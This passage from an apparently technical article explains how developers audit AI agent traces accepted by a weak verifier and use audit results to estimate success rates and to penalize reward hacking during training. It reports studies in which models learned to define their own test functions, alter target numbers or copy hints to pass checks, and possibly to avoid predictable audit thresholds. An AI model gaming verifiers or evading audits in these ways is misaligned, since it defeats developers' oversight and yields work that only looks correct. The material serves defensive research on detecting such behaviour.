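N is usually large, so the width depends mostly on how far the predictions are from the outcomes. The prediction is 1 for every accepted trace, so the predictions can't distinguish one accepted trace from another. They become useful when the audit also covers rejected traces.

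Suppose an auditor checks 100 traces drawn from everything the agent produced, and the developer has the filter's verdicts on 1,000 more. The audit alone estimates the agent's success rate with a standard error of 5.0 percentage points. Subtracting the filter's measured error from its acceptance rate lowers the standard error to 3.6 points. Without the filter's verdicts, the auditor would have to check 194 traces to get the same precision.

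A useless filter that accepted 66% of traces at random would make the estimate worse, raising the standard error to 7.0 points. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by multiplying the predictions by a factor λ chosen from the data. At λ = 0 the estimate uses only the audit, and at λ = 1 it is the formula above. With the filter from the running example, the best λ is about 0.74, and the standard error is 3.3 points.

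Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tests this method on language models that judge other models' answers. In simulated comparisons of two models, the *PPI++* intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time, even with poor judges, if each model had its own labeled sample. Poor judges still made the estimates less stable, and Fiedler recommends treating every estimate more cautiously in that case instead of just switching methods.

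### How many audits are enough

Estimating the overall success rate with a standard error of 2 percentage points takes about 620 audits in the running example, or about 245 with a tuned correction and a very large pool of filter verdicts. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives formulas for such calculations and warns that counting predictions as trusted labels understates the required sample size.

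Rare failures need far more. If a failure has probability r, the chance of finding none in n random audits is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

r ≈ 3/n

If 300 audits find no failures, the failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 failure-free audits.

The bound also applies only to the population the developer sampled. A behavior that makes up 2% of accepted traces will appear about six times in 300 audits, and six clean results are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%. Large differences between common behaviors are much easier to find. In the running example, an audit of 66 accepted traces would contain about 18 with the habit, including 12 failures, and 48 without it, with no failures. The developer would see this difference only by recording which traces have the habit and comparing the two groups.

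### Unequal audit probabilities

A developer who already suspects the habit can audit traces that have it at a higher rate. With the same expected total of 66 audits, they could check 30% of the 180 accepted traces with the habit and 2.5% of the 480 without it. Each failure found then counts as 3.3 failures if the trace has the habit and 40 if it doesn't. The standard error of the estimated number of successes falls from 33 to 17.

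This works well because the suspicion is correct. If the traces without the habit contained 27 or more failures, the weight of 40 would make the estimate noisier than sampling every trace with equal probability would. The same risk arises when the developer uses a judge's score to choose which traces to audit. Traces that look safe should keep a reasonable chance of selection, because a confident judge can be wrong, and a single unexpected failure with a huge weight can swing the estimate, as happened at Stripe.

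Audits that aim only to catch bad traces can be more selective. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* trains models on several responses to each prompt and audits the prompts with the fewest accepted responses first. Early in training on programming problems, 55% to 63% of these checks caught a false acceptance, compared with 44% to 46% for audits in random order. But prompts with many accepted responses often had no chance of being audited, so the results can't be weighted to give an estimate for all accepted traces.

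Selection probabilities can differ between traces, but the developer has to choose the traces with random numbers and store each probability before seeing the result. User complaints help find faults, but nobody knows the probability that a given fault leads to a complaint. An auditor who skips traces that are hard to check also changes the selection probabilities. The developer should record those traces as unresolved and report how much the estimate would change if all of them had failed.

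### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers had a similar problem evaluating diagnostic tests. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of prostate-specific antigen, a blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only if the result is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so they know little about how many men below the threshold have cancer. Checking mostly positive results makes a test's detection rate and false alarm rate both look higher than they are.

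Begg and Greenes's 1983 correction applies the disease rate among checked positives to all positives, then does the same for negatives. This is inverse propensity scoring with one probability of being checked for each test result.

In the running example, suppose an auditor checks 10% of accepted traces and 5% of rejected ones. The auditor finds 12 failures among 66 accepted traces and 17 among 17 rejected traces. Without weighting, the filter appears to have accepted 12 of 29 failures, or 41%. Weighting the accepted failures by 10 and the rejected ones by 20 gives the correct figure of 120 of 460, or 26%.

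The correction assumes that only the test result determines who gets checked. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that when this holds, the share of positive patients who have the disease is unbiased even without correction. That share can be wrong when doctors also use other information about the patient to decide whom to check. An engineer who audits the accepted traces that look suspicious causes the same problem, and selecting traces at random prevents it.

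The correction is also unreliable when the test misses few cases, as simulations in the paper on prostate testing showed. If one of the 17 rejected traces had been good, it would have counted as 20 false rejections. When false rejections are rare, the estimated rate depends on whether the sample happens to include one.

An audit is also biased if it checks accepted and rejected traces by different standards, such as when engineers check the accepted traces and a language model checks the rejected ones. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same problem in a study of lung scans. Only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal results received the standard follow-up test, and the researchers relied on a different standard for the other 74.

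Researchers often overlooked these problems. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review that found unrecognized verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, and another that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies.

### Auditors who make mistakes

An audit estimates how often the auditor would approve a trace, which equals the success rate only if the auditor is right. Suppose the auditor in the running example misses 20% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of successes. Among accepted traces, the estimated failure rate would be 55% instead of 67% for those with the habit, and 5% instead of zero for the others. The developer would still see that the habit is the problem.

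An auditor's mistakes matter more when failures are rare. If 1% of accepted traces fail and the auditor wrongly flags 2% of the good ones, about two-thirds of the flagged traces will be false alarms. A second, independent reviewer can check every flagged trace because there are so few. To find failures the first auditor missed, the reviewer should also check a random sample of the approved traces, without seeing the first verdict.

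Mistakes that the auditor shares with the filter are more dangerous than random ones. If the auditor missed 79% of false acceptances, as the models that re-solved medical questions did, the estimate would be about 25 instead of 120, and checking more traces would not correct it. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* assumes a reliable auditor and warns that training would otherwise push the model toward the auditor's blind spots.

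Moya and colleagues define an audit as a check that reveals whether a response is correct. They prove that a developer needs outside information, but the proof doesn't show how to obtain a perfect auditor. In practice, the developer can choose an auditor that uses different evidence from the filter. If the filter runs tests, the auditor can read the issue, use the changed program, or ask the user a week later.

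The developer can also plant traces with known faults, such as an alias in place of a rename, and count how many the auditor catches. This only tests for faults that somebody has already thought of. If every available auditor misses some other kind of fault, the audit won't reveal it.

### Audited traces that enter training

Suppose the developer trains a judge model on the 66 audited traces, uses it as the new filter, and estimates its errors on the same 66. The judge may have memorized the correct verdicts, in which case its measured error would be zero even if it still accepts bad traces elsewhere. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) makes the general point that the predictions have to be independent of the labeled data, or the confidence intervals will be too narrow.

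The developer can prevent leakage by keeping a slice of the audited traces out of training. Whole tasks or users should be assigned to this slice, since a near-copy of an audited trace in the training set can leak almost as much as the trace itself. If labels are too scarce to set aside, the developer can split them into several parts and test the judge on each part after training it on the others. This measures the judge's errors fairly, but it doesn't prevent leakage through a language model that has trained on the same traces.

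An audit sample becomes less reliable with repeated use, even if it stays out of training. If the developer tries 20 filters and keeps the one that scores best on the sample, that score will be too optimistic, for the same reason that the best of many off-policy estimates is. Scoring the chosen filter on a fresh random sample solves this.

### Error rates that go stale

An audit's results apply to the model as it was when the audit was done. In the running example, the filter initially accepts 26% of failures. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the standard way to use such a rate, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Cai and colleagues apply this correction for known error rates to rewards.

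After five rounds of training, the habit has spread and the filter accepts 66% of failures. A developer who still used the old 26% would estimate a success rate of 72%, when the true rate is 40%. The model would seem to have improved by 18 points since the start, when it had become 14 points worse.

Fiedler found that reused error rates can also reverse a comparison between two models. One judge's J, the measure of how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.09 for one model's answers to biology questions and 0.38 for another's. Using the same error rates for both models in this comparison gave a confident estimate in the wrong direction. In simulations with a large enough difference in J, the corrected comparison was worse than one based on the judge's raw scores.

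Keeping separate rates for each behavior helps. In every round of the running example, one-third of accepted traces with the habit succeed, and all accepted traces without it succeed. Applying these two rates to the new mix of traces gives the correct 40%. But the rates can change, for example if the model starts using the habit on harder tasks, so the developer still needs fresh audits. Landesberg and Narayan's residual test, which checks a judge on a small sample from each new policy, can also run separately for each time period.

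A held-out slice shows drift only when the change is large compared with the sampling error. With 200 audits per round, the difference between two rounds has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The first round's drop in success, from 54% to 52%, would be too small to detect, while the drop to 40% after five rounds would probably be detectable. The developer can see the habit's share rise from 20% to 27% much sooner, because counting a known habit in the full log requires no audits.

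## Using audit results in training

A developer who has audited a sample of accepted traces can delete the failures, give less weight to behaviors that often fail, or penalize the model for producing them. Deleting failures is the simplest option and has the smallest effect.

### Deleting failures and weighting by precision

Suppose the developer in the running example audits a random 10% of the 660 accepted traces and deletes every failure found. This removes about 12 of the 120 false acceptances. The habit then makes up 168 of the remaining 648 traces, or 26%, compared with 27% without the audit. To hold the habit at 20%, the developer would have to audit half of the accepted traces.

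The same 66 audits can do more, because they also give an estimate of each behavior's *precision*, the share of its accepted traces that are correct. The developer can use it to weight every accepted trace, audited or not:

| | Accepted | Precision | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the habit | 180 | 1/3 | 60 |
| Without the habit | 480 | 1 | 480 |

A model that imitates the weighted traces will show the habit 11% of the time, the same share as if the developer had selected on true success. The weights work because

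acceptance rate × precision = probability that a trace is both accepted and correct

Precision weights use the auditor's findings, unlike inverse propensity weights, which left the habit at 20%. If the rates stay constant, each round halves the habit's odds, and its share falls below 1% after five rounds.

Rough estimates are enough to reduce the habit's share. Only about 18 of the audited traces show the habit, so the estimate of its precision has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Any value within two standard errors would still shrink the habit's share, to between 4% and 17%. The weights never exceed 1, and the 660 traces keep an effective sample size of 583.

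Precision weights, like inverse propensity weights, require the developer to have recorded which traces show the habit. They also can't restore good traces that the filter rejected. Recovering those would require auditing rejected traces as well.

The weights fix how many traces with the habit the model trains on, but two-thirds of those traces are still wrong. A developer can improve on this slightly by giving audited successes a weight of 1, audited failures a weight of 0, and unaudited traces their behavior's precision. The habit's expected total weight is still 60. Training only on the 54 audited successes would remove all the bad traces, but also nine-tenths of the good ones.

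### Projected audit correction

Imitation can show the model a bad trace less often, but reinforcement learning can also push the model away from it. Moya and colleagues do this with *projected audit correction*, which adds a second term to each training update:

1. Compute g, the gradient of the acceptance probability. Ordinary training moves the model's parameters along g.
2. Estimate h, the gradient of the probability of a false acceptance. Each audited false acceptance contributes the gradient of its log-probability divided by its audit probability. All other responses contribute zero, and the average runs over everything the model generated.
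3. Remove the part of h that points along g: h⊥ = h − (h · g / ‖g‖²) · g
4. Move the parameters along g − λ · h⊥, where λ sets the strength of the correction.

Because h⊥ is orthogonal to g, the correction does not change how fast acceptance is rising at that moment. The verifier in this analysis never rejects a correct response, so however much the correction slows the growth of false acceptances, it speeds up the growth of correct responses by the same amount.

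Suppose one request has three possible responses, each with its own parameter. The model gives the correct response 30% of the time, a false acceptance 30%, and a rejected response 40%. The table shows how fast each probability changes when λ is 2:

| Update | Correct | False acceptance | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier reward alone | +0.043 | +0.043 | −0.086 |
| Subtracting 2h | +0.090 | −0.090 | 0 |
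| Subtracting 2h⊥ | +0.133 | −0.047 | −0.086 |

Subtracting h without the projection would stop acceptance from growing. It can have worse effects in a larger model, because responses share parameters. When Moya and colleagues tried this with a small neural network, correct responses and false acceptances both declined at first.

False acceptances become less likely only if the correction outweighs the pressure from the verifier's reward, which requires λ · ‖h⊥‖² > h · g. In the example, λ has to be above 0.96. If the audits cover every false acceptance and the correction stays strong enough, the share q of accepted responses that are wrong obeys

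q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) · q(0) + (D / 4λκ) · (1 − e^(−λκt))

Here κ measures how strongly the correction acts relative to q, and D is an upper limit on the pressure toward errors. The starting share fades, and a stronger correction lowers the limit on what remains. The bound assumes exact gradients. With a low audit rate, the estimate of h is right on average but can point in the wrong direction in any single batch.

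Moya and colleagues tested the method on the language model Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to rules in the prompt, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for its last two digits, so the model could pass by copying it. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 30% correct responses, 30% false acceptances and 40% rejected responses, then trained it for 20 rounds with GRPO.

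With GRPO alone, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the auditor checked every accepted response and 95.2% when it checked a random quarter. Checking a quarter was probably enough because nearly all the false acceptances came from copying the hint, so a few audited examples showed what training needed to correct. A filter with many unrelated weaknesses would need more audits.

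### The reward for a caught hack

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* leaves the gradient alone and changes the rewards. The paper calls a false acceptance a hack, and compares audit methods in two environments where models had already learned to cheat:

| | LeetCode | Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Solve a programming problem | Reach a target number using given numbers |
| Hack | Define a test function that the grader then runs | Change the target in the solution file |
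| Stronger check | The problem's real tests | The original numbers and target |
| Model | Qwen3-4B, trained through a small set of added weights | Qwen2.5-3B, all weights trained |
| Responses per prompt | 16 | 8 |
| Reward for passing, for failing | 3.5, 0.5 | 1.2, 0.2 |
| Audit budget | 33% of passes | 28% of passes |

A pass is any response that the weak verifier accepts. Each run lasted 40 training steps and started from a checkpoint where about a quarter of responses were hacks.

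If a caught hack gets the same reward as an ordinary failure, the model may learn nothing from the group, because GRPO learns only from reward differences within a group. In a LeetCode group with four hacks rewarded 3.5 each and 12 failures rewarded 0.5 each, the average reward before the audit is 1.25, so each hack has an advantage of +2.25 and each failure −0.75. If the audit catches all four hacks and lowers their rewards to 0.5, all 16 rewards are equal and every advantage is zero.

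The *reflected penalty* puts a caught hack as far below the failure reward as a pass is above it. If a is the reward for passing and b the reward for failing, a caught hack gets

c = 2b − a

which is −2.5 in LeetCode and −0.8 in Countdown-Code. In the group of 16, each hack now has an advantage of −2.25 and each failure +0.75, the exact reverse of before.

In LeetCode, the team audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step. In the last ten steps, 46% of responses were hacks when caught hacks got the failure reward, compared with 0.04% when they got the reflected penalty (one seed each). When the team audited every pass in three further seeds, between 1% and 21% of responses were still hacks under the failure reward, and none were under the reflected penalty.

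The failure reward works poorly partly because a response can solve the problem and still define its own test function. Such a response passes the stronger check, so training reinforces the cheating code along with the solution.

### Weighting for hacks that nobody catches

A random audit misses most hacks, and each missed hack keeps its full reward. With the reflected penalty and a 33% chance of an audit, a hack in LeetCode earns an average of 3.5 − 0.33 × 6, or 1.52, while an honest failure earns 0.5. With this penalty and independent audits, a hack earns less on average than an honest failure only if the audit rate is above 50%.

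Inverse propensity scoring offers a way around this by making the penalty larger when audits are rarer. Let p be the audit probability and r the reward for a caught hack. The average reward for a hack should equal the target c:

(1 − p) · a + p · r = c

Solving for r gives

r = a + (c − a) / p

In Countdown-Code, a is 1.2, c is −0.8 and p is 0.28, so a caught hack gets 1.2 − 2/0.28, or −5.94.

If GRPO only subtracts the group's average reward, the expected update is then the same as if somebody had audited every pass. But GRPO usually also divides by the group's standard deviation, and a reward of −5.94 inflates it. Consider a group of eight with four hacks and four failures, in which the auditor catches one hack:

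| | Reward | Normalized advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Caught hack | −5.94 | −2.42 |
| Each uncaught hack | 1.2 | +0.59 |
| Each failure | 0.2 | +0.17 |

In a group of K responses, no normalized advantage can be below −(K − 1)/√K, which is −2.47 for a group of eight, so a larger penalty would have little effect. The three uncaught hacks get higher advantages than the honest failures.

The total push toward hacking is the sum of the advantages of all hacks in the group, divided by the group size. In this group it is +0.468 without audits and −0.468 if the auditor checks every pass. With per-item weighting it averages +0.016, so the model would become slightly more likely to hack. In a single Countdown-Code run with normalization, 19% of responses in the last ten steps were still hacks, compared with 0.8% without normalization.

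Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman (2026) avoid the problem by correcting the advantages after normalization. As *Audit Where Hacks Pay* describes their method, an auditor checks all the passes in a randomly chosen group, and each response's advantage becomes

A_weak + (Z / q) · (A_full − A_weak)

A_weak is the advantage based on the weak verifier's rewards, and A_full is the advantage after a full audit. Z is 1 if the auditor checks the group and 0 otherwise, and q is the probability of a check. The corrected advantage averages to A_full over many audits, but individual updates are noisy. At an audit rate of 28%, a hack in the group of eight has an advantage of +0.94 if the group isn't audited and −5.75 if it is.

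### Auditing groups with few passes first

Instead of increasing the penalty, the team also tried concentrating the audits where a missed hack does most harm. If k of the K responses in a group pass and the rest fail, each pass has a normalized advantage of

√( (K − 1)(K − k) / (K · k) )

For a group of 16, this gives

| Passes in the group | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of each pass | 3.75 | 1.68 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0 |

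A hack that is the only pass in its group is reinforced nearly seven times as strongly as a hack among 12 passes. Checking either one takes a single use of the stronger check. Passes on prompts that the model mostly fails are also more likely to be hacks.

*Low-pass budgeted audits* sort the groups in each batch by number of passes and check whole groups, starting with those with the fewest passes, until the budget runs out. If the next group would exceed the budget, the auditor checks it with a probability chosen so that average use equals the budget. The team proves that this minimizes the remaining training push toward hacks, provided that a label is never worth more in a group with more passes. The proof covers methods that select whole groups by their number of passes and give every caught hack the same reward.

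The LeetCode results show how much the order matters. They cover three seeds, except for the run without audits. Every audited run used the reflected penalty and the same budget rule.

| Audit method | Hacks in the last ten steps | Average labels used |
|---|---|---|
| None (one seed) | 53% | 0 |
| Individual passes at random | 46–56% | about 2,650 |
| Whole groups in random order | 36–52% | 2,575 |
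| Whole groups, fewest passes first | under 0.2% | 1,353 |

On new problems, 49% to 62% of responses were hacks after random group audits, compared with at most 0.3% after low-pass audits. In a single Countdown-Code run, random group audits ended with 50% hacks, compared with 0.08% for low-pass audits. Low-pass audits also used about half as many labels as random group audits, because the budget is a share of the passes and fewer responses pass once the hacks disappear.

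Accuracy on new LeetCode problems hardly differed between the two group methods, so the hacking did not replace correct solutions. After training with random group audits, over 90% of responses in most difficulty groups defined their own test function. But only 2% of responses to the easiest third of problems were hacks, compared with 32% for the hardest third, because the cheating code affects the verdict only when the solution is wrong. A developer who audited only easy tasks would have seen almost no false acceptances.

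Low-pass audits also need a large enough budget. When the team cut the budget to 10% of passes in LeetCode, hacks made up 40% and 45% of responses late in training in two seeds. At 20%, hacks almost disappeared in both seeds. In a single run at 10%, multiplying the changes to audited groups' advantages by 3.1 reduced hacks to 0.04%.

The push on hacks, calculated before a run began, correctly predicted whether the run would suppress hacking in 33 of 39 cases. The team had committed to 16 of the 39 predictions in advance, and 13 of those were right. Only the direction of the push was informative, not its size. In a LeetCode pilot with one seed, a rule was designed to produce a more negative push than low-pass audits, but it ended with 48% hacks, compared with 31% for low-pass audits.

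### What noisy corrections cost

In Countdown-Code, low-pass audits, per-item weighting and the group-level correction all reduced hacking to about 2% or less, but the models differed in how well they solved new problems. The table shows how much more accurate the model trained with low-pass audits was than each alternative on 1,000 test problems, in percentage points.

| Compared with | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
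|---|---|---|---|
| Per-item weighting | +6.1 | +11.8 | +7.3 |
| Group-level correction | +8.0 | +11.5 | +10.0 |
| Auditing every pass | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.2 |

Both weighting methods are designed to reproduce the average update of a full audit. The full audit did about as well as low-pass audits, so targeting its average update can't explain the loss. The likely causes are random variation around that update and the choice of which groups to audit. The full audit used about 5,000 labels per run, compared with about 1,400 for low-pass audits.

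Some of the gap with per-item weighting came from answers that ran past the length limit. Among complete answers, low-pass audits still led by 4.5 to 5.9 points. Per-item weighting also ran without normalization, but removing normalization from low-pass audits too increased their lead to 14.0 and 9.4 points in the two seeds tested.

In a single run, the team recovered most of the accuracy lost with the group-level correction by auditing groups with fewer passes more often, while keeping the weights that make the correction unbiased. Accuracy rose by 6.8 points, to within 1.2 points of the accuracy with low-pass audits. However, the team chose the audit rates using another 5,250 labels that did not count toward the training budget.

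Projected audit correction did badly in this environment. The original version ruined the model within one step, so the team adapted the projection to their optimizer. Hacks then rose to 65% of late responses, compared with 15% without the projection (one seed each). The method still rewards hacks as passes and relies on the correction to outweigh that reward. Its guarantees also assume a simpler optimizer. The 97.2% result from the digit task therefore doesn't show that the method will work elsewhere.

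The team tested better and narrower selection in two other single-seed runs. In one, they gave the selection rule the true labels in advance, and training needed only 648 labels to match low-pass audits. In the other, they trained only on audited groups. Hacking also disappeared, but responses grew longer, and 34% of responses to new problems had no answer, almost all because they hit the length limit.

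### Precise estimates and effective updates

Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman favor auditing groups with more passes, the opposite of the low-pass rule. Without training a model, they measured how precisely random audits of a fixed set of coding agents' attempts could estimate the training signal that a full test suite would have given.

Suppose one group of 16 has two passes and another has ten, and the passes in each group are either all hacks or all correct.

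| | Two passes | Ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| Labels needed to audit the group | 2 | 10 |
| Error in the hack count if all are hacks and nobody checks | 2 | 10 |
| Squared error per label | 2 | 10 |
| Push on each hack | 2.56 | 0.75 |

Developers should audit the larger group more often if they want to estimate the number of hacks, because missing a hack there causes a much larger error. If they want to stop the model from learning to hack, they should start with the smaller group, where each label reverses more than three times as much of training's push toward hacking.

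Auditing groups with many passes more often isn't always the best way to improve precision, though. The allocation that helped the group-level correction audited these groups less often, and the team had chosen it to reduce the variance of normalized advantages. Normalization gives every group with unequal rewards the same total squared advantage. If a group's passes are all hacks, a full audit therefore changes its advantages by the same total squared amount whether it has two passes or ten, but the group with two needs fewer audits. The best allocation depends on what the developer is estimating and on whether the estimate is for measurement or training.

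### Frequent audits and severe penalties

The same average penalty can come from many mild penalties or a few severe ones. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) compared these options in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* for a model that learns from another model's scores. They trained Qwen3-1.7B against a small reward model, which served as the filter, and used the average of two larger reward models as the auditor.

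Wang and colleagues let each unaudited response keep the small model's score. An audited response got the auditor's score instead, minus a penalty if the small model had overrated it by more than a set tolerance. The penalty was F times the excess, and they kept the product of F and the audit probability at 1. Two other language models then compared the trained model's answers with those it gave before reinforcement learning.

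| Audit rate | Fine multiplier F | Win rate over the starting model | Gain in score that the auditor did not confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | – | 66.6% | 41% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |

In results averaged over three seeds, the win rate across the audited conditions rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Wang and colleagues attribute part of the effect to noise. The most negative advantage was −28.7 at a 2% audit rate and −7.5 at 20%, so a few penalized responses dominated each update when audits were rare. Per-item weighting has the same weakness, since a smaller audit probability also means a larger penalty.

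More frequent audits also give the model more of the auditor's scores to learn from. To separate this effect from that of the fines, Wang and colleagues ran audits at a 5% rate without fines and got a win rate of 68.0%. The fines therefore seem to account for most of the gain at 5%, but they did not run this test at 20%.

The comparison holds the average fine constant but lets the cost of auditing vary. Over a full run, a 5% audit rate meant about 15,000 audits and a 20% rate about 61,000. The additional 46,000 audits raised the win rate by only half a point, so a rate near 5% would have been the best value in this experiment for a developer who pays for each audit.

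Wang and colleagues also tried targeted audits, which checked responses that the small reward model scored much higher than a second small reward model did. The win rate was 73.1%, the highest of any partial audit. But the rule checked 8.2% of responses instead of the intended 5%, and the gain per audit was about the same as with random audits at 5%. The model also produced slightly more responses just below the audit threshold than expected. This may be an early sign that models learn to avoid a predictable rule, although the difference from random audits could be chance.

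Random audits did well here and failed in LeetCode. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues increased the fine as audits became rarer, whereas the reflected penalty stays the same, so hacking still increases expected reward at low audit rates. They also targeted audits at responses on which two reward models disagreed, and these are not necessarily the responses that training reinforces most.

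Two remedies that used no auditor did worse than no remedy. A length penalty lowered the win rate to 60.4%, and using the lower of two reward models' scores as the reward lowered it to 61.4% (two seeds each).

### From these experiments to deployment logs

All these experiments trained on fresh responses from the current model, but a deployment log contains responses from an earlier version. Weighting an old trace by the ratio of its probabilities under the new and old models also multiplies its penalty. In Countdown-Code, per-item weighting lowers a caught hack's reward by 7.1. If the new model were three times as likely as the old one to produce that response, the reduction would be about 21. Long traces also add noise to the ratio.

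Starting audits with groups that have few passes also requires several responses to the same prompt, which deployment logs rarely contain. If the developer compares each trace with the batch average instead, every accepted trace gets the same advantage, which removes the main reason for starting with those groups. Auditing the behaviors that fail most often would then make more sense.

Precision weighting suits such a log better, and it extends to reinforcement learning. The developer gives each accepted trace a reward equal to its behavior's precision, so an accepted trace with the habit gets 1/3 and any other accepted trace gets 1. Traces with the habit then receive an average reward of 0.9 × 1/3, or 0.3, which is their true success rate. This applies the audit's findings to every trace and avoids extreme penalties. None of these papers tests it, and its benefit depends on the developer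 recognizing the behaviors that matter.

The stronger checks in LeetCode and Countdown-Code were also unusually convenient, because a program gave a reliable verdict at once. An engineer who needed 15 minutes to check each agent trace would spend 350 hours on the 1,400 labels that low-pass audits used in 40 training steps. If the developer retrained the model every few hours, many verdicts would arrive after the next version was in use. Those verdicts could still improve the estimate of a habit's precision, but a penalty for an individual trace would come late.

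The models had between half a billion and 4 billion parameters, and hacks were already common when the audits began. New hacks are harder to catch because they are still rare. If 1% of the 256 responses in a training step are hacks and the auditor checks a random third of the passing responses, it will catch less than one hack per step on average.

Short runs can make a correction look more lasting than it is. In one LeetCode run with a 10% audit budget, the team raised the penalty for a caught hack to −11.5. Hacks fell to 2% of responses by steps 16 to 20 but were back at 10% by the end of the run. When the team continued training with a restarted optimizer, hacks reached 45% within ten more steps.
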